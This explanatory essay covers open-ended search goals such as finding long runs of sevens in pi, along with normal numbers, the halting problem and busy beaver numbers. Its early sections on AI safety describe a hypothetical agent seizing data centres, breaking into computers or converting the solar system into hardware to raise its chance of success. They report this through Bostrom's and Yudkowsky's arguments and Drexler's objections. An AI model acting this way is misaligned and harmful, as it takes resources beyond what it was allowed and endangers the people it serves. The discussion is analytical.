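# Open-ended search goals that may never be met, and how to bound the resources they use

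## What a search goal without a guaranteed end is

A search goal is a goal that an agent can meet only by finding an object with a stated property, where the object might not exist. An agent is any system, human or artificial, that chooses its actions to bring about some result. A mathematician looking for a counterexample to a conjecture has a search goal, as does a computer program that scans the digits of pi for a particular string. Search goals come up in mathematics, decision theory (the study of rational choice) and research on AI safety, where writers have used them to show how a harmless-sounding request could lead a very capable machine to use far more resources than anyone intended.

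A search without a guaranteed end succeeds when it finds its object, but it has no clear point of failure. However long it has run without success, the object might still lie a little further on.

One example is an agent that is rewarded only if it finds k sevens in a row in the decimal digits of pi, where k is a whole number fixed in advance. The digits go on forever without settling into a repeating pattern, and a computer can calculate as many of them as time and memory allow. The search is short if k is 2 or 3, but nobody knows whether the digits contain a run of 1,000 sevens.

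The success condition, the test for whether the goal has been met, is easy to state. The agent must name a position n such that the digits from position n to position n + k − 1 are all sevens. The condition includes no deadline or budget, and a run of k − 1 sevens earns no partial credit.

### Within reach, out of reach, absent

Let N be the position at which the first run of k sevens ends, if there is one. Let R be the last position the agent could ever examine, given all the time, memory and computing power it could obtain. Then the agent is in one of three situations:

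- The run is within reach: N exists and is no greater than R.
- The run is out of reach: N exists but is greater than R.
- The run is absent: pi contains no such run, and there is no N.

At the start, the agent cannot tell which of these cases it is in. After checking a trillion digits without finding a run, it has learned only that N, if it exists, is greater than a trillion. The digits it has checked are consistent with a run that begins at the next digit, a run too far out for any physical computer to reach, or no run at all.

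However, the number R depends on the agent, not on pi. A faster processor, a second machine or another century of electricity raises R, and may bring within reach a run that the agent could not have found before. More hardware does not help an agent whose run does not occur in pi, but that agent has the same evidence as the others and, if it reasons the same way, will want the same hardware.

Two other kinds of goal are easy to confuse with this one. "Print the first million digits of pi" is a finite job: a programmer can work out beforehand roughly how many steps it takes, and when the last digit comes out the work is over. "Make as many paperclips as possible" has no ceiling, since every further paperclip adds value and no number of them is enough. The search for sevens does have a ceiling, because one run is worth everything there is to get, and it still has no guaranteed end. Both the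 paperclip goal and the search for sevens are open-ended goals, in the sense that no finite amount of effort is guaranteed to leave nothing further to gain. (An order for exactly one million paperclips can turn out to be open-ended as well, if the agent is never quite sure of its count.)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) writes in *The Superintelligent Will* that one can easily conceive of an AI whose sole basic goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate decimals of pi indefinitely, or to maximise the number of paperclips. Counting the sand is a finite task, but the other two goals have no upper limit. The AI that calculates pi closely resembles the agent that searches for sevens. Both spend their time producing digits, so an observer would have trouble telling them apart until a run turned up. However, the AI that calculates pi gains a little from every digit and never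 finishes, while the searching agent gains nothing until it finds a run and then has nothing left to do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, called goals of this last sort "once-off" goals. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines a once-off goal as one that no future event can undo after the agent has fulfilled it. After that, he argued, even the agent's own continued existence has no value to it. He was less sure what the agent would then do. It might become inactive, lock on to some leftover subgoal, or act at random. Finding a run of sevens in pi is a once-off goal, because the digits of pi never change. But if the run is absent or out of reach, the agent never fulfills the goal, so the goal keeps giving it reasons to act.

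### Utility and resources

The usual account of how such an agent chooses starts from utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. In the search for sevens, the utility is 1 if the agent finds a run and 0 if it does not. An expected-utility maximiser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the largest total. Here the total equals the probability of ever finding the run, so the agent takes whichever plan makes success most likely.

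Suppose, for illustration, that the agent sees a 40% chance that the run lies among the digits its present computer can reach, a 5% chance that it lies among the extra digits a large data centre could reach, and a 55% chance that it lies further out or doesn't exist. Staying with the present computer has an expected utility of 0.40. Getting control of the data centre has an expected utility of 0.45, provided that the attempt does not itself endanger the search, so the maximiser tries to get control of it. It would do the same if the data centre added only a 0.01% chance of finding the run, because its utility function ignores the cost of a data centre to anyone.

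The 55% of cases in which both plans fail do not affect the choice, because both plans score zero in them. Even an agent that is nearly certain that the run does not exist will rank its plans by what they achieve if it does. Doubt about the target lowers the agent's expectations but gives it no reason to prefer the plan that uses fewer resources.

Resource acquisition means gaining computing power, energy, money or materials as a means to a goal. Bostrom's general argument for expecting it is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims, including acquiring resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He added that an agent may often find further accumulation is not worthwhile if it lacks an easy way to gather resources or the technology to turn them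 into something useful. The same may hold for an agent with equally powerful competitors.

A purely intellectual goal can lead to demands on the physical world because calculation needs hardware, and somebody owns that hardware. Self-Aware Systems, the website of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If the robot learns about the internet, it may realise that running programs on other people's computers would improve its play, which gives it a motive to break into them.

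### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

The best-known story about a search goal that gets out of hand concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture Bernhard Riemann made in 1859 about the zeros of a certain function, with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. In the story, someone asks a machine to settle the conjecture. The machine concludes that it needs more computing power and converts all the matter it can get into computers, killing everyone in the process. The request is a search goal in the sense used here because the machine must find a proof or a disproof, and nobody could be sure that either existed until an AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026.

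Yudkowsky described the scenario in 2001, calling it the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". In his version, the machine turns the solar system into "computronium", matter rearranged to compute. In his glossary, he recalled first hearing the idea, in slightly different words, from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also credit Minsky in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, writing that he "once suggested" that such a program might take over the resources of the Earth.

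There is some independent support for this. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recalled that in about 1990 Minsky, then chairing his doctoral committee, remarked that turning the resources of the universe into computers is a potential subgoal of a machine trying to play perfect chess. Drexler said in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that Minsky had told him to write up the ideas from their discussions and that he had put it off for decades. So two people who spoke with Minsky remember something similar. But Drexler's memory is of chess, which is an enormous but in principle finite problem, and he published it some 25 years later.

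Minsky's own writing from the period comes close to the scenario. Minsky (1984), in the *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, warned that the more freedom people give their servants in choosing the means, the more they risk having their goals misread, and he cited Faust and the Sorcerer's Apprentice. He thought the "ultimate risk" would come with goal-achieving programs that make themselves steadily more powerful, since a slight accident of careless design could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. The epilogue doesn't mention a mathematical problem or a machine that builds more computers. It seems fair to credit Minsky with the core idea that a machine with an abstract task might convert the world into hardware. There is weaker evidence that he chose the Riemann hypothesis as the task, consisting of one hedged recollection and a sentence in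 a textbook, which may not be independent of each other.

Yudkowsky treated the story as an example of a design error he called a "subgoal stomp", in which a step towards a goal destroys what the goal was for. Later retellings tend to leave this out. He saw two ways it could happen. In the first, a machine with decent overall goals might not look far enough ahead to see that dismantling the solar system would harm the people who had asked for the proof. Yudkowsky did not find this very worrying, because a crude check, such as counting the grams of matter an action would affect, could trigger closer thought, and a machine clever enough to dismantle the solar system should be clever enough to see the problem. He also expected smaller mistakes of the same kind to appear in the laboratory first.

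The other route is to make the proof the machine's top-level goal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky was scathing about anyone who would do this. He argued that the goal loses its context when a person gives it to a machine. The person wants the proof as part of a life in which there is somebody to read it, and does not want it badly enough to kill six billion people, but the machine is given none of that context. The agent that looks for sevens is in the same position, because finding the run is its only goal. Greater intelligence would not stop it from converting the solar system, because it has no other goal that this would conflict with.

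Bostrom discussed the scenario in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and named the wider pattern "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, describes it as a failure in which an AI pursuing some goal redirects most resources to infrastructure at humanity's expense. The post's examples are the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe and the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom distinguished this from "perverse instantiation", in which the machine satisfies the wording of a request in a way nobody wanted, for instance by making people smile by directly manipulating their facial muscles. With infrastructure profusion, the result can be exactly what the person asked for. Any proof the machine delivers is correct, and the damage comes from the resources used to find it.

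Yudkowsky thought the catastrophe required either a shortsighted machine or a reckless designer. Bostrom emphasized that goals which look modest can lead a competent agent to the same result, so a designer might cause it without being reckless. He had already written in 2012 that one "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence with the final goal of calculating pi would limit its activities to avoid infringing on human interests.

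The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage that *Superintelligence 12* reproduces, objects that such stories project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the idea of intelligence. He points out that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom would agree with that point, which is close to his own thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The argument for resource acquisition assumes that an agent has a goal that more resources would serve and that it notices this, but not that it likes power.

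Drexler's objection seems more serious, because it concerns whether anyone will build the kind of agent the argument assumes. In the 2018 talk, he said that people had formed the idea of a rational, utility-directed agent by abstracting from human beings, when they knew little about what advanced AI would look like. The AI systems that were actually developed perform tasks "in bounded time with bounded resources". A translation system takes in text and puts out text, which doesn't require the resources of a solar system. Drexler did allow for "nasty scenarios" if someone set a reinforcement learner (a system that learns from reward) loose on the internet to maximise money, open-ended and without checks. Both he and Bostrom would worry about a capable agent with an open-ended goal, and they differ mainly on how natural it is to end up with one.

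For any particular search, we need to find out both when the agent stops and what it acquires before then, because one doesn't determine the other. A program that looks for a thousand sevens on one old laptop, with no way to get a second, may run until the laptop breaks without harming anyone. An agent that is certain to stop after a year could still take over every data centre it can reach in that time.

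## How long a rare pattern takes to find in the digits of pi

Estimates of how long a search for k sevens in the digits of pi should take treat the digits as rolls of a fair ten-sided die, which makes the expected time easy to work out. Each digit is actually fixed by the definition of pi. The digits have looked like die rolls in the large statistical tests so far, but nobody has proved that they will continue to do so.

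### Normal numbers

The mathematician Émile Borel gave this kind of evenness a precise form in 1909, with the idea of a normal number. Take a block E of k decimal digits, and let A(E, n) be the number of times E occurs among the first n digits of some number, counting overlapping occurrences separately. In the form that Campbell (2026), in *Abelian-normal decimal expansions*, uses, the number is normal in base 10 if, for every block E of every length k,

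A(E, n) / n → 1 / 10^k as n grows without limit.

In a number that is normal in base 10, in the long run each digit appears once in every ten places on average, each pair of digits once in every hundred, and 777 once in every thousand. The definition for another base b replaces 10 with b.

Borel proved that almost every real number is normal in every base, meaning that a number between 0 and 1 whose digits are chosen at random is normal with probability 1. For any one block of digits in any one base, the law of large numbers implies that the block appears with the expected frequency with probability 1. All the combinations of block and base fit in one endless list, and since each has probability zero of failing, the probability that any of them fails is also zero. Infinitely many numbers are still not normal, including every fraction (1/3 is 0.333…). The theorem doesn't settle whether pi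 is normal, because pi is not a randomly chosen number.

A search is certain to succeed eventually if every finite block of digits occurs somewhere, however rarely, which is a much weaker condition than normality. For example, writing out the whole numbers in order, with n zeros after each number n, gives 0.10200300040000… Every block occurs in this number, because every block is part of some whole number. But zeros take up nearly all of it in the long run, so it is far from normal. An agent that searched it for a thousand sevens in a row would still be certain to find them eventually.

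However, equally common digits do not guarantee that every block appears. Campbell, working with the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro, constructed a number in which all ten digits are equally common. Longer blocks also have the right frequencies if each block is counted together with its rearrangements. The construction starts from a string of two-digit pairs in which every pair is equally common, then changes each pair 10 into 01, each 21 into 12 and each 02 into 20. After that, no pair in the string is 10. The block 10710 therefore never occurs, because wherever it started, one of its two 10s would have to be a pair. A search for 10710 in this number would never end, even though the digits are balanced.

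### Champernowne's constant and pi

The best-known normal number, published by David Champernowne in 1933, consists of the whole numbers written in order after the decimal point, 0.123456789101112…. You can calculate where any whole number is written by counting the digits before it. The one-digit numbers take 9 places, the two-digit numbers take 180, and the numbers from 100 to 776 take 2,031, so 777 begins at place 2,221. (Three sevens also appear earlier, at place 144, where 77 meets 78.) For a thousand sevens, the same method gives a position that is itself 1,003 digits long, and a laptop can calculate it at once. An agent searching this constant instead of pi would need only this short calculation and not a data centre.

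Nobody knows a comparable way to calculate the position of a given block of digits in pi. Even calculating the digit at a given position soon becomes infeasible as positions get larger. Tao (2026), discussing which open problems deserve attention, used the 10^10^10th digit of pi as an example of an open problem that anyone can make up.

Mendonça (2026) notes in *On the Normality of the Concatenated Fibonacci Constant* that no one has proved pi is normal in any base. Because pi is irrational, at least two of the ten digits must occur infinitely often in its decimal expansion, but no one knows which two. No proof rules out the possibility that the digit 7, for example, stops appearing somewhere beyond the digits known today.

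Other familiar numbers are no easier. No one knows whether half of the binary digits of the square root of 2 are ones. A mathematician named Isaac claimed in 2006 to have proved that they are, using an assumption about binary expansions that he called Condition (TU). *Isaac's Condition (TU) is false* (2026) gives a counterexample to that assumption. Mendonça points out that the number made by writing the powers of two in a row, 0.248163264…, is also an unsolved case, although it is built much like Champernowne's.

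The closest thing to a proof for pi is a conditional result from David Bailey and Richard Crandall (2001), in *On the Random Character of Fundamental Constant Expansions*. They started from a formula that produces the digits of pi in base 16, and turned it into a calculation that anyone can repeat step by step. Begin with x = 0. At step n, multiply x by 16, add the fraction

(120n² − 89n + 16) / (512n⁴ − 1024n³ + 712n² − 206n + 21),

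and keep only the part after the point. As n grows, x gets ever closer to what remains of pi when one drops all the digits before a certain place. The next k base-16 digits form a given block exactly when that remainder falls in a particular interval of width 1/16^k. So if the values of x spread evenly between 0 and 1, every block has the right frequency and pi is normal in base 16.

Bailey and Crandall's Hypothesis A conjectures that any calculation of this type either closes in on a finite set of values or spreads evenly. Pi is irrational, which excludes the first possibility, so the hypothesis would make pi normal in base 16, the base the formula uses, and therefore also in base 2. It would not help an agent that is looking for sevens in pi's decimal digits, because a number can be normal in base 2 without being normal in base 10.

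### Testing the known digits

In *Can π generate itself?*, Razeto and Rossi (2026) tested all 314 trillion digits of pi that anyone had calculated. They cut the digits into groups of 14 and read each group as a point in a square, with seven digits for each coordinate. If the points are random, about pi/4 of them should land inside a quarter circle. The roughly 22.4 trillion points gave an estimate for pi of 3.14159313, about 1.4 standard errors too high. Random points would miss by at least that much about 17% of the time.

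Their other test is more relevant to a search. The digits come in 628 files, and in each file Razeto and Rossi counted how often every seven-digit sequence appeared. Each of the ten million possible sequences should appear about 7,100 times per file, and the counts varied about as much as expected by chance. A number like Campbell's would have failed this test, because every seven-digit sequence containing 10710 would have been missing.

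*The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) reproduces a picture by Francisco Javier Aragón Artacho in which 100 billion digits of pi determine the steps of a walk. The path wanders like a random one.

This is good evidence about short blocks, but applying it to long ones is an extrapolation, since checking the frequency of 20-digit blocks would take far more than 10^20 digits. Nobody has a reason to think that long blocks depart from their expected frequencies, and it would be very odd if they did. Still, a search for a rare pattern relies on this extrapolation, because rare patterns are long blocks, which no test has covered.

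### The chance of success

Suppose, then, that the digits do behave like independent die rolls. At any one starting place, a given block of k digits has a chance of 1/10^k of appearing. N digits offer about N starting places, and the chance that the block is missing from all of them is about (1 − 1/10^k)^N, which for large k is very nearly exp(−N/10^k). So the chance of finding the block somewhere in N digits is

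P ≈ 1 − exp(−N/10^k).

The chance of finding a k-digit block in N digits of pi depends only on the ratio of N to 10^k. Searching 10^k digits gives a 63% chance of success, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6 times as many digits. Each extra digit in the block makes the search ten times longer. Not having found the block so far doesn't change the chance of finding it in the next stretch of digits, which affects when it makes sense to stop.

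StorageReview, a website that tests data-storage hardware, set the record for N by computing 314 trillion digits on a single server between 31 July and 18 November 2025. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) confirms the figure. For that many digits, the formula gives a chance of about 96% of finding a given block of 14 digits, 27% for 15 digits and 3% for 16.

The 27% is best read as a share of blocks rather than a chance, because the known digits of pi are public and anyone with enough patience can check whether a given block is among them. About 27% of the 10^15 possible 15-digit blocks should occur somewhere in those digits.

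### Why sevens take longer

The formula treats blocks that start at neighbouring positions as independent, although they share most of their digits. This assumption makes no practical difference for a block like 1234567, but it makes a small difference for a run of sevens, which is easiest to see in the average waiting time.

Let W(k) be the average number of digits the agent has to read until it has seen k sevens in a row. It must first see k − 1 sevens in a row, which takes W(k − 1) digits on average, and then read one more. One time in ten that digit is a seven and the search is over. Nine times in ten it is something else, the run is broken, and the agent has to start again from nothing. So

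W(k) = W(k − 1) + 1 + (9/10) × W(k),

which simplifies to W(k) = 10 × (W(k − 1) + 1). Starting from W(0) = 0, this gives 10, 110, 1,110 and so on, or in general

W(k) = (10^(k+1) − 10) / 9.

A block of k digits that cannot overlap with itself takes exactly 10^k digits to find on average, and the run of sevens takes about 11% longer. In random digits, 77 and 78 are equally common, but occurrences of 77 can overlap, as they do in 777, which contains two. Because 77 comes in bunches without being more frequent overall, the gaps between bunches have to be longer. A search for 78 is also less likely to have to start over after finding a 7. If the next digit is another 7, the digit after that can still complete 78, whereas any digit other than 7 forces a search for 77 to start again.

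A bunch holds 10/9 occurrences on average, so the chance of success for sevens becomes about 1 − exp(−0.9 × N/10^k). The two formulas give the following chances for 314 trillion digits.

| Length of the pattern | Block that cannot overlap itself | Run of sevens |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 95.7% | 94.1% |
| 15 | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| 16 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 17 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The runs of sevens found in pi fit this well enough. The first three sevens in a row start at the 1,589th decimal place, compared with an average wait of 1,110 digits, and a fourth seven follows them.

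### How far a search could go

In 1853 the English schoolmaster William Shanks published pi to 607 decimal places, which, Samora writes, was further than anyone had written it before. The record is now about 500 billion times longer, but the length of the pattern one can expect to find grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits searched, so it has increased by fewer than 12 digits. *Records Set by y-cruncher*, a list kept for the program that has set the recent records, shows that Peter Trueb reached 22.4 trillion digits in November 2016. The record has grown fourteenfold in the nine years since, and a search can now expect to find patterns a little over one digit longer.

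StorageReview's run used 4,305 kilowatt-hours, or 13.7 for each trillion digits. Calculating 10^20 digits would give a 63% chance of finding a given 20-digit block. If energy use grew only in proportion to the number of digits, that calculation would take the output of a large power station for about two months. It would also need about eleven million of the solid-state drives used for working storage, compared with 34 in the record run.

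*Computational Capacity of the Universe* (Lloyd, 2002) estimates that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang, on about 10^90 bits (more if gravity can store information). If all of those operations had gone into calculating pi, and each had produced one digit, which is far too generous, the search would have covered 10^120 digits, and we could expect it to find a pattern about 120 digits long. Memory might run out sooner, because the programs that set records store all the digits while they work. The 10^90 bits would hold about 3 × 10^89 decimal digits, enough to find a pattern of about 89 digits.

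These figures are rough, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. If Lloyd's estimate were off by a factor of a billion, the limit would change by nine digits. His bound grows with the square of the universe's age, so a universe ten times older would raise the limit by about two digits.

An agent that has to go through the digits one by one therefore cannot realistically expect to find a run of a thousand sevens. The chance that such a run lies within the first 10^120 digits is about 1 in 10^880. A theorem could still help if it gave the position of a run directly, as arithmetic does for Champernowne's constant. Nobody has found such a theorem for pi or shown that one is impossible.

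### Brouwer's digits and Wittgenstein's sevens

Philosophers of mathematics were interested in patterns in pi well before computers could search for them. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer held that a mathematical statement is true only if someone can prove it by a construction, a view known as intuitionism. He therefore rejected the rule that every statement is either true or false, and in 1923 he used the block 0123456789 to show why. Nobody then knew whether the block occurs in pi or had a method that was sure to find out.

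Brouwer used this uncertainty to define a number. If the block first begins at position m, the number is (−1/2)^m, which is positive when m is even and negative when m is odd. If the block never appears, the number is 0. Since nobody could tell which case held, Brouwer denied that the number was positive, negative or zero.

In 1997 Yasumasa Kanada's group in Tokyo calculated pi to 51.5 billion digits and found the block, beginning at place 17,387,594,880. That is an even number, so Brouwer's number is positive. The average wait for a ten-digit block of this kind is 10 billion digits, and a wait at least this long has a probability of about 18%, so the block appeared only a little late. The discovery doesn't weaken Brouwer's argument, which needs only a question that is still undecided, such as whether pi contains a thousand sevens in a row. No computer will settle that question by reading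 the digits in order.

In notes from the late 1930s and early 1940s, later published as *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what it means to wonder whether 777 occurs in pi. He imagined people who calculate digits until the end of the world. God, being omniscient, would know whether they reach 777 in that time. But Wittgenstein denied that omniscience could decide whether they would have reached it later if the world had lasted longer, because he thought even God could settle a mathematical question only by doing mathematics.

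When he wrote this, the longest published calculation was still by Shanks, who had extended it to 707 places. The sevens begin at the 1,589th place, and the ENIAC computer reached them in 1949, when it calculated 2,037 places.

Most mathematicians would disagree with both men. They hold that pi either contains a thousand sevens in a row or doesn't, whether or not anyone can find out. The distinction between a run that exists but is too far along to reach and one that doesn't exist depends on that view. The searching agent doesn't need this distinction, because it gains nothing in either case.

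### What a proof of normality would change

A proof that pi is normal in base 10 would settle the question that Brouwer and Wittgenstein raised, because it would show that every finite block of digits, including any finite run of sevens, occurs infinitely often.

A proof that pi is normal would not, by itself, tell the agent where to find the run or limit how far away it could be. Normality depends only on how the digits behave in the long run, so changing a finite stretch of them doesn't affect it. If someone replaced the first 10^120 digits of a normal number with zeros, the result would still be normal, but no search that Lloyd's limit allows would find a single seven in it.

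If mathematicians could prove how quickly the frequencies of digit patterns in pi settle down, they might be able to calculate a position by which a run of k sevens must have appeared. The search would then have a known maximum length, like printing the first million digits. For a thousand sevens, that maximum would almost certainly be far too large for any physical computer, but the agent would know the most work it could have left. Normality alone would guarantee only that an unlimited search would eventually succeed.

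## Why a search cannot show that its target does not exist

If an agent finds a run of a thousand sevens in pi, it can report the position, and anyone with enough computing power can confirm that the run exists. But however many digits the agent searches without finding one, it can't rule out such a run, because infinitely many digits are always left.

An agent searching a finite list can check every entry and truthfully report that the target isn't there. In an infinite space, the agent can confirm that the target exists by finding it, but it can never rule the target out by searching, because there is always more left to check.

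### Semi-decidable questions

A question is semi-decidable if some program halts and prints "yes" whenever the answer is yes, and never prints "yes" when the answer is no. When the answer is no, the program may run forever. "Does this block of digits occur in pi?" is semi-decidable because a program can compute the digits in order, and print "yes" and halt if it finds the block.

A question is decidable if some program always halts with the right answer. A semi-decidable question becomes decidable if there is also a program that halts exactly when the answer is no. A computer can then run the two programs in turn, one step at a time, and one of them must halt. The searching agent has a program that halts if the block is there, but it lacks one that halts if the block is absent.

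In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and therefore cannot exist as described.

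Turing's theorem rules out a single method for determining whether any given search will end. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular search will never end, and some parts of mathematics have a general method. As Unverifiable World's *The Mathematician at the Wall* points out, a mechanical procedure can settle every statement of Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication.

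Even when a question is decidable, an agent may have no known way to answer it. "Does pi contain a run of k sevens?" is decidable. Either pi contains runs of every length, and a program that always prints "yes" is correct, or there is a longest run, of some length L, and the correct program prints "yes" for every k up to L and "no" for every k above it. So a program that always halts with the right answer exists, but nobody knows which program it is, so the agent can't use it.

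### Machines that look for counterexamples

Turing stated his theorem for an imaginary computer now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and symbol, a rule specifies either the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or that the machine halts.

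Some of these machines are nearly pure examples of an agent with a search goal. One can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. According to Wikipedia's *Goldbach's conjecture*, it holds for every even number below 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved it. The machine goes through these even numbers in order and tries every way of splitting each one into two primes. It halts if it reaches one that cannot be split this way. The machine therefore halts if the conjecture is false and runs forever if it is true.

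Such a machine can be very small. In *27-state Turing machine and Goldbach's conjecture*, Leng (2024) verified one with 27 states using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and then reduced it to 25 states.

The Riemann hypothesis needs a larger machine. It says that all the non-trivial zeros of Riemann's zeta function lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, so a counterexample would be a zero off that line. A machine doesn't have to calculate zeros to look for one, because mathematicians have found equivalent statements about whole numbers. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the hypothesis is true exactly when every whole number n above 5,040 satisfies

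σ(n) < e^γ × n × ln ln n,

where σ(n) is the sum of all the numbers that divide n, and e^γ is a constant of about 1.781. A program can test one n after another and halt if the inequality fails. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Three announcements*, a blog post from 2016, reported that he, Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear had built a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis has a counterexample. An earlier version had 5,372 states.

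In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson argued that the number of states fairly measures how complicated such a search is. Because the tape starts blank, all of the complexity has to be in the machine.

These machines have a success condition but no budget and no rule for giving up. They don't need more resources, because their tape is endless and running longer uses nothing up. On real hardware, memory is limited and computation costs money. As a deliberately ironic exercise, the software engineer Jeremy Kun (2021) wrote a program that used Robin's inequality to look for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis. He set it running on rented Amazon servers and forgot about it for a few weeks. Nothing in the program would have stopped it, and it ran until he saw the bill and shut the servers down.

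### Busy beaver numbers as deadlines

The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine of this kind takes when started on a blank tape. In principle, running any n-state machine for BB(n) steps would show whether it ever halts. If someone knew BB(25), they could run the Goldbach machine for that many steps. If it still hadn't halted, it never would, and the conjecture would be true. Aaronson pointed out that any upper bound on BB(n) would do just as well, because one could run all the n-state machines up to that bound and find the exact value.

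The deadline is known for five-state machines. Mill (2024), in *BusyBeaver(5) is 47,176,870*, quotes an explanation of the result: any five-state machine that runs for more than 47,176,870 steps will run forever. An ordinary laptop can run that many steps in about a second. A machine that ran for exactly this long had held the record since 1989, but no one proved until 2024 that no other could beat it. According to marvinborner, in *Researchers Formally Verify Fifth Busy Beaver Value S(5) = 47,176,870*, the proof enumerated 181,385,789 machines and determined whether each one halts. Researchers could state the deadline only after they had proved, by other means, that all the machines still running would never stop.

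The value for six states is unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the best lower bound as

BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1,

which a contributor known as mxdys proved in June 2025. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so that 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10). That tower of three tens already dwarfs the 10^120 operations that Lloyd allowed the whole universe. The bound for BB(6) is a tower of tens whose height is itself a tower of tens, and the height of that one is a tower of about eight tens. Even the much smaller record from 2022 was impossible to write out in ordinary digits. Quanta Magazine (2025) noted that someone who carved a digit into every atom in the cosmos would run out of atoms before making any measurable progress.

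BB(25) is larger still, so no agent could wait for the Goldbach machine's deadline to pass. It would also be hard for an agent to learn what the deadline was. When a reader suggested that knowing such a number would settle Goldbach's conjecture, Aaronson agreed, but replied that nobody would find the number without solving Goldbach first. No program can calculate BB(n) for every n, because that program would solve the halting problem.

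At the end of October 2026, mxdys's list still had 1,303 six-state machines that might or might not halt. One unsolved machine, Antihydra, follows a sequence that starts at 8 and multiplies each term by 1.5, rounding down, to give 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. The machine halts if at any point the sequence so far has more than twice as many odd terms as even ones. Suppose that odd and even terms turn up as randomly as fair coin flips. Twice the number of even terms, minus the number of odd ones, should then be about 500 by the thousandth term, and the machine halts only if this margin falls to −1. The chance that the margin ever drops by 1 from its current value is about 0.618, so the chance that it ever drops by 501 is 0.618^501, or roughly 1 in 10^105.

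BusyBeaverWiki calls Antihydra "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously". The argument for this treats the machine's sequence as random, which it isn't, so without a proof busy beaver researchers still count the machine as unsolved. The wiki also lists machines that should halt by the same kind of argument, but nobody has proved that they do.

### Counterexamples a very long way out

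Mathematicians have good reason to want proofs. Several conjectures held up in every case that anyone could check and were still false.

In 1919 George Pólya suggested that at least half of the whole numbers up to any limit of 2 or more have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that this is false for some limit, and R. Sherman Lehman found a specific one two years later. Minoru Tanaka identified the smallest, 906,150,257, in 1980. A computer can now reach it in seconds, but someone working by hand could have spent a lifetime finding only confirmations.

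Franz Mertens made a related conjecture in 1897 about the numbers up to n that are not divisible by any square greater than 1. Some of these have an even number of prime factors and the rest have an odd number. Mertens conjectured that for every n above 1, the sizes of the two groups differ by less than the square root of n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985, but their proof didn't produce a specific counterexample. Greg Hurst later checked every n up to 10^16 and found none. In 2023 John Rozmarynowycz and Seungki Kim showed that one must exist below about e^(1.96 × 10^19), a number with about 8.5 billion billion digits.

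The most famous case concerns the logarithmic integral, li(x), a smooth formula that estimates how many primes there are up to x. The estimate is slightly too high at every x anyone has checked, except the very smallest. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it eventually becomes too low, and then switches between too high and too low infinitely often. His student Stanley Skewes showed in 1933, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the first switch comes before 10^10^10^34, a bound now known as Skewes's number. Later work lowered the bound to about 1.4 × 10^316, and calculations suggest that the first switch is close to that value. If so, an agent that counted upwards would fail to reach it even with every operation in Lloyd's universe.

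These failures differ from a long wait for sevens. If the digits of pi behave like die rolls, the digits already checked are a fair sample of those to come, but small numbers can be a bad sample of large ones. The error in li(x), for example, combines a steady bias in one direction with infinitely many waves from the zeros of the zeta function. The waves mostly cancel, so the bias determines the sign unless an extremely rare coincidence of peaks overcomes it. Checking more small cases adds confirmations without getting anywhere near such a coincidence.

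In all three cases, mathematicians showed that a counterexample existed before anyone could name one. At that point, an agent that had to name the number to succeed would not yet have met its goal, but it would know that the search wasn't hopeless.

### Proving that the target does not exist

Theory can also show that a target does not exist. An agent looking for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture could search in parallel for a proof that there isn't one. Every proof in a formal system is a finite string of symbols, and a computer can check whether each step follows the rules. So a program can list all strings in order of length and halt when it reaches a valid proof that no counterexample exists. If there is such a proof, the program will eventually find it, but for any interesting problem this would take absurdly long, so in practice people and AI systems rely on ideas about where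 to look.

In November 2026 such a search succeeded for the Riemann hypothesis. Until then the evidence had come mostly from calculation. Xavier Gourdon's 2004 computation, one of several listed on the mathematics wiki nLab, covered the first ten trillion zeros, and a more rigorous check published by David Platt and Tim Trudgian in 2021 covered about 12.4 trillion. Every zero they checked was on the critical line. After Mertens's conjecture and Skewes's number, few mathematicians would have considered this conclusive.

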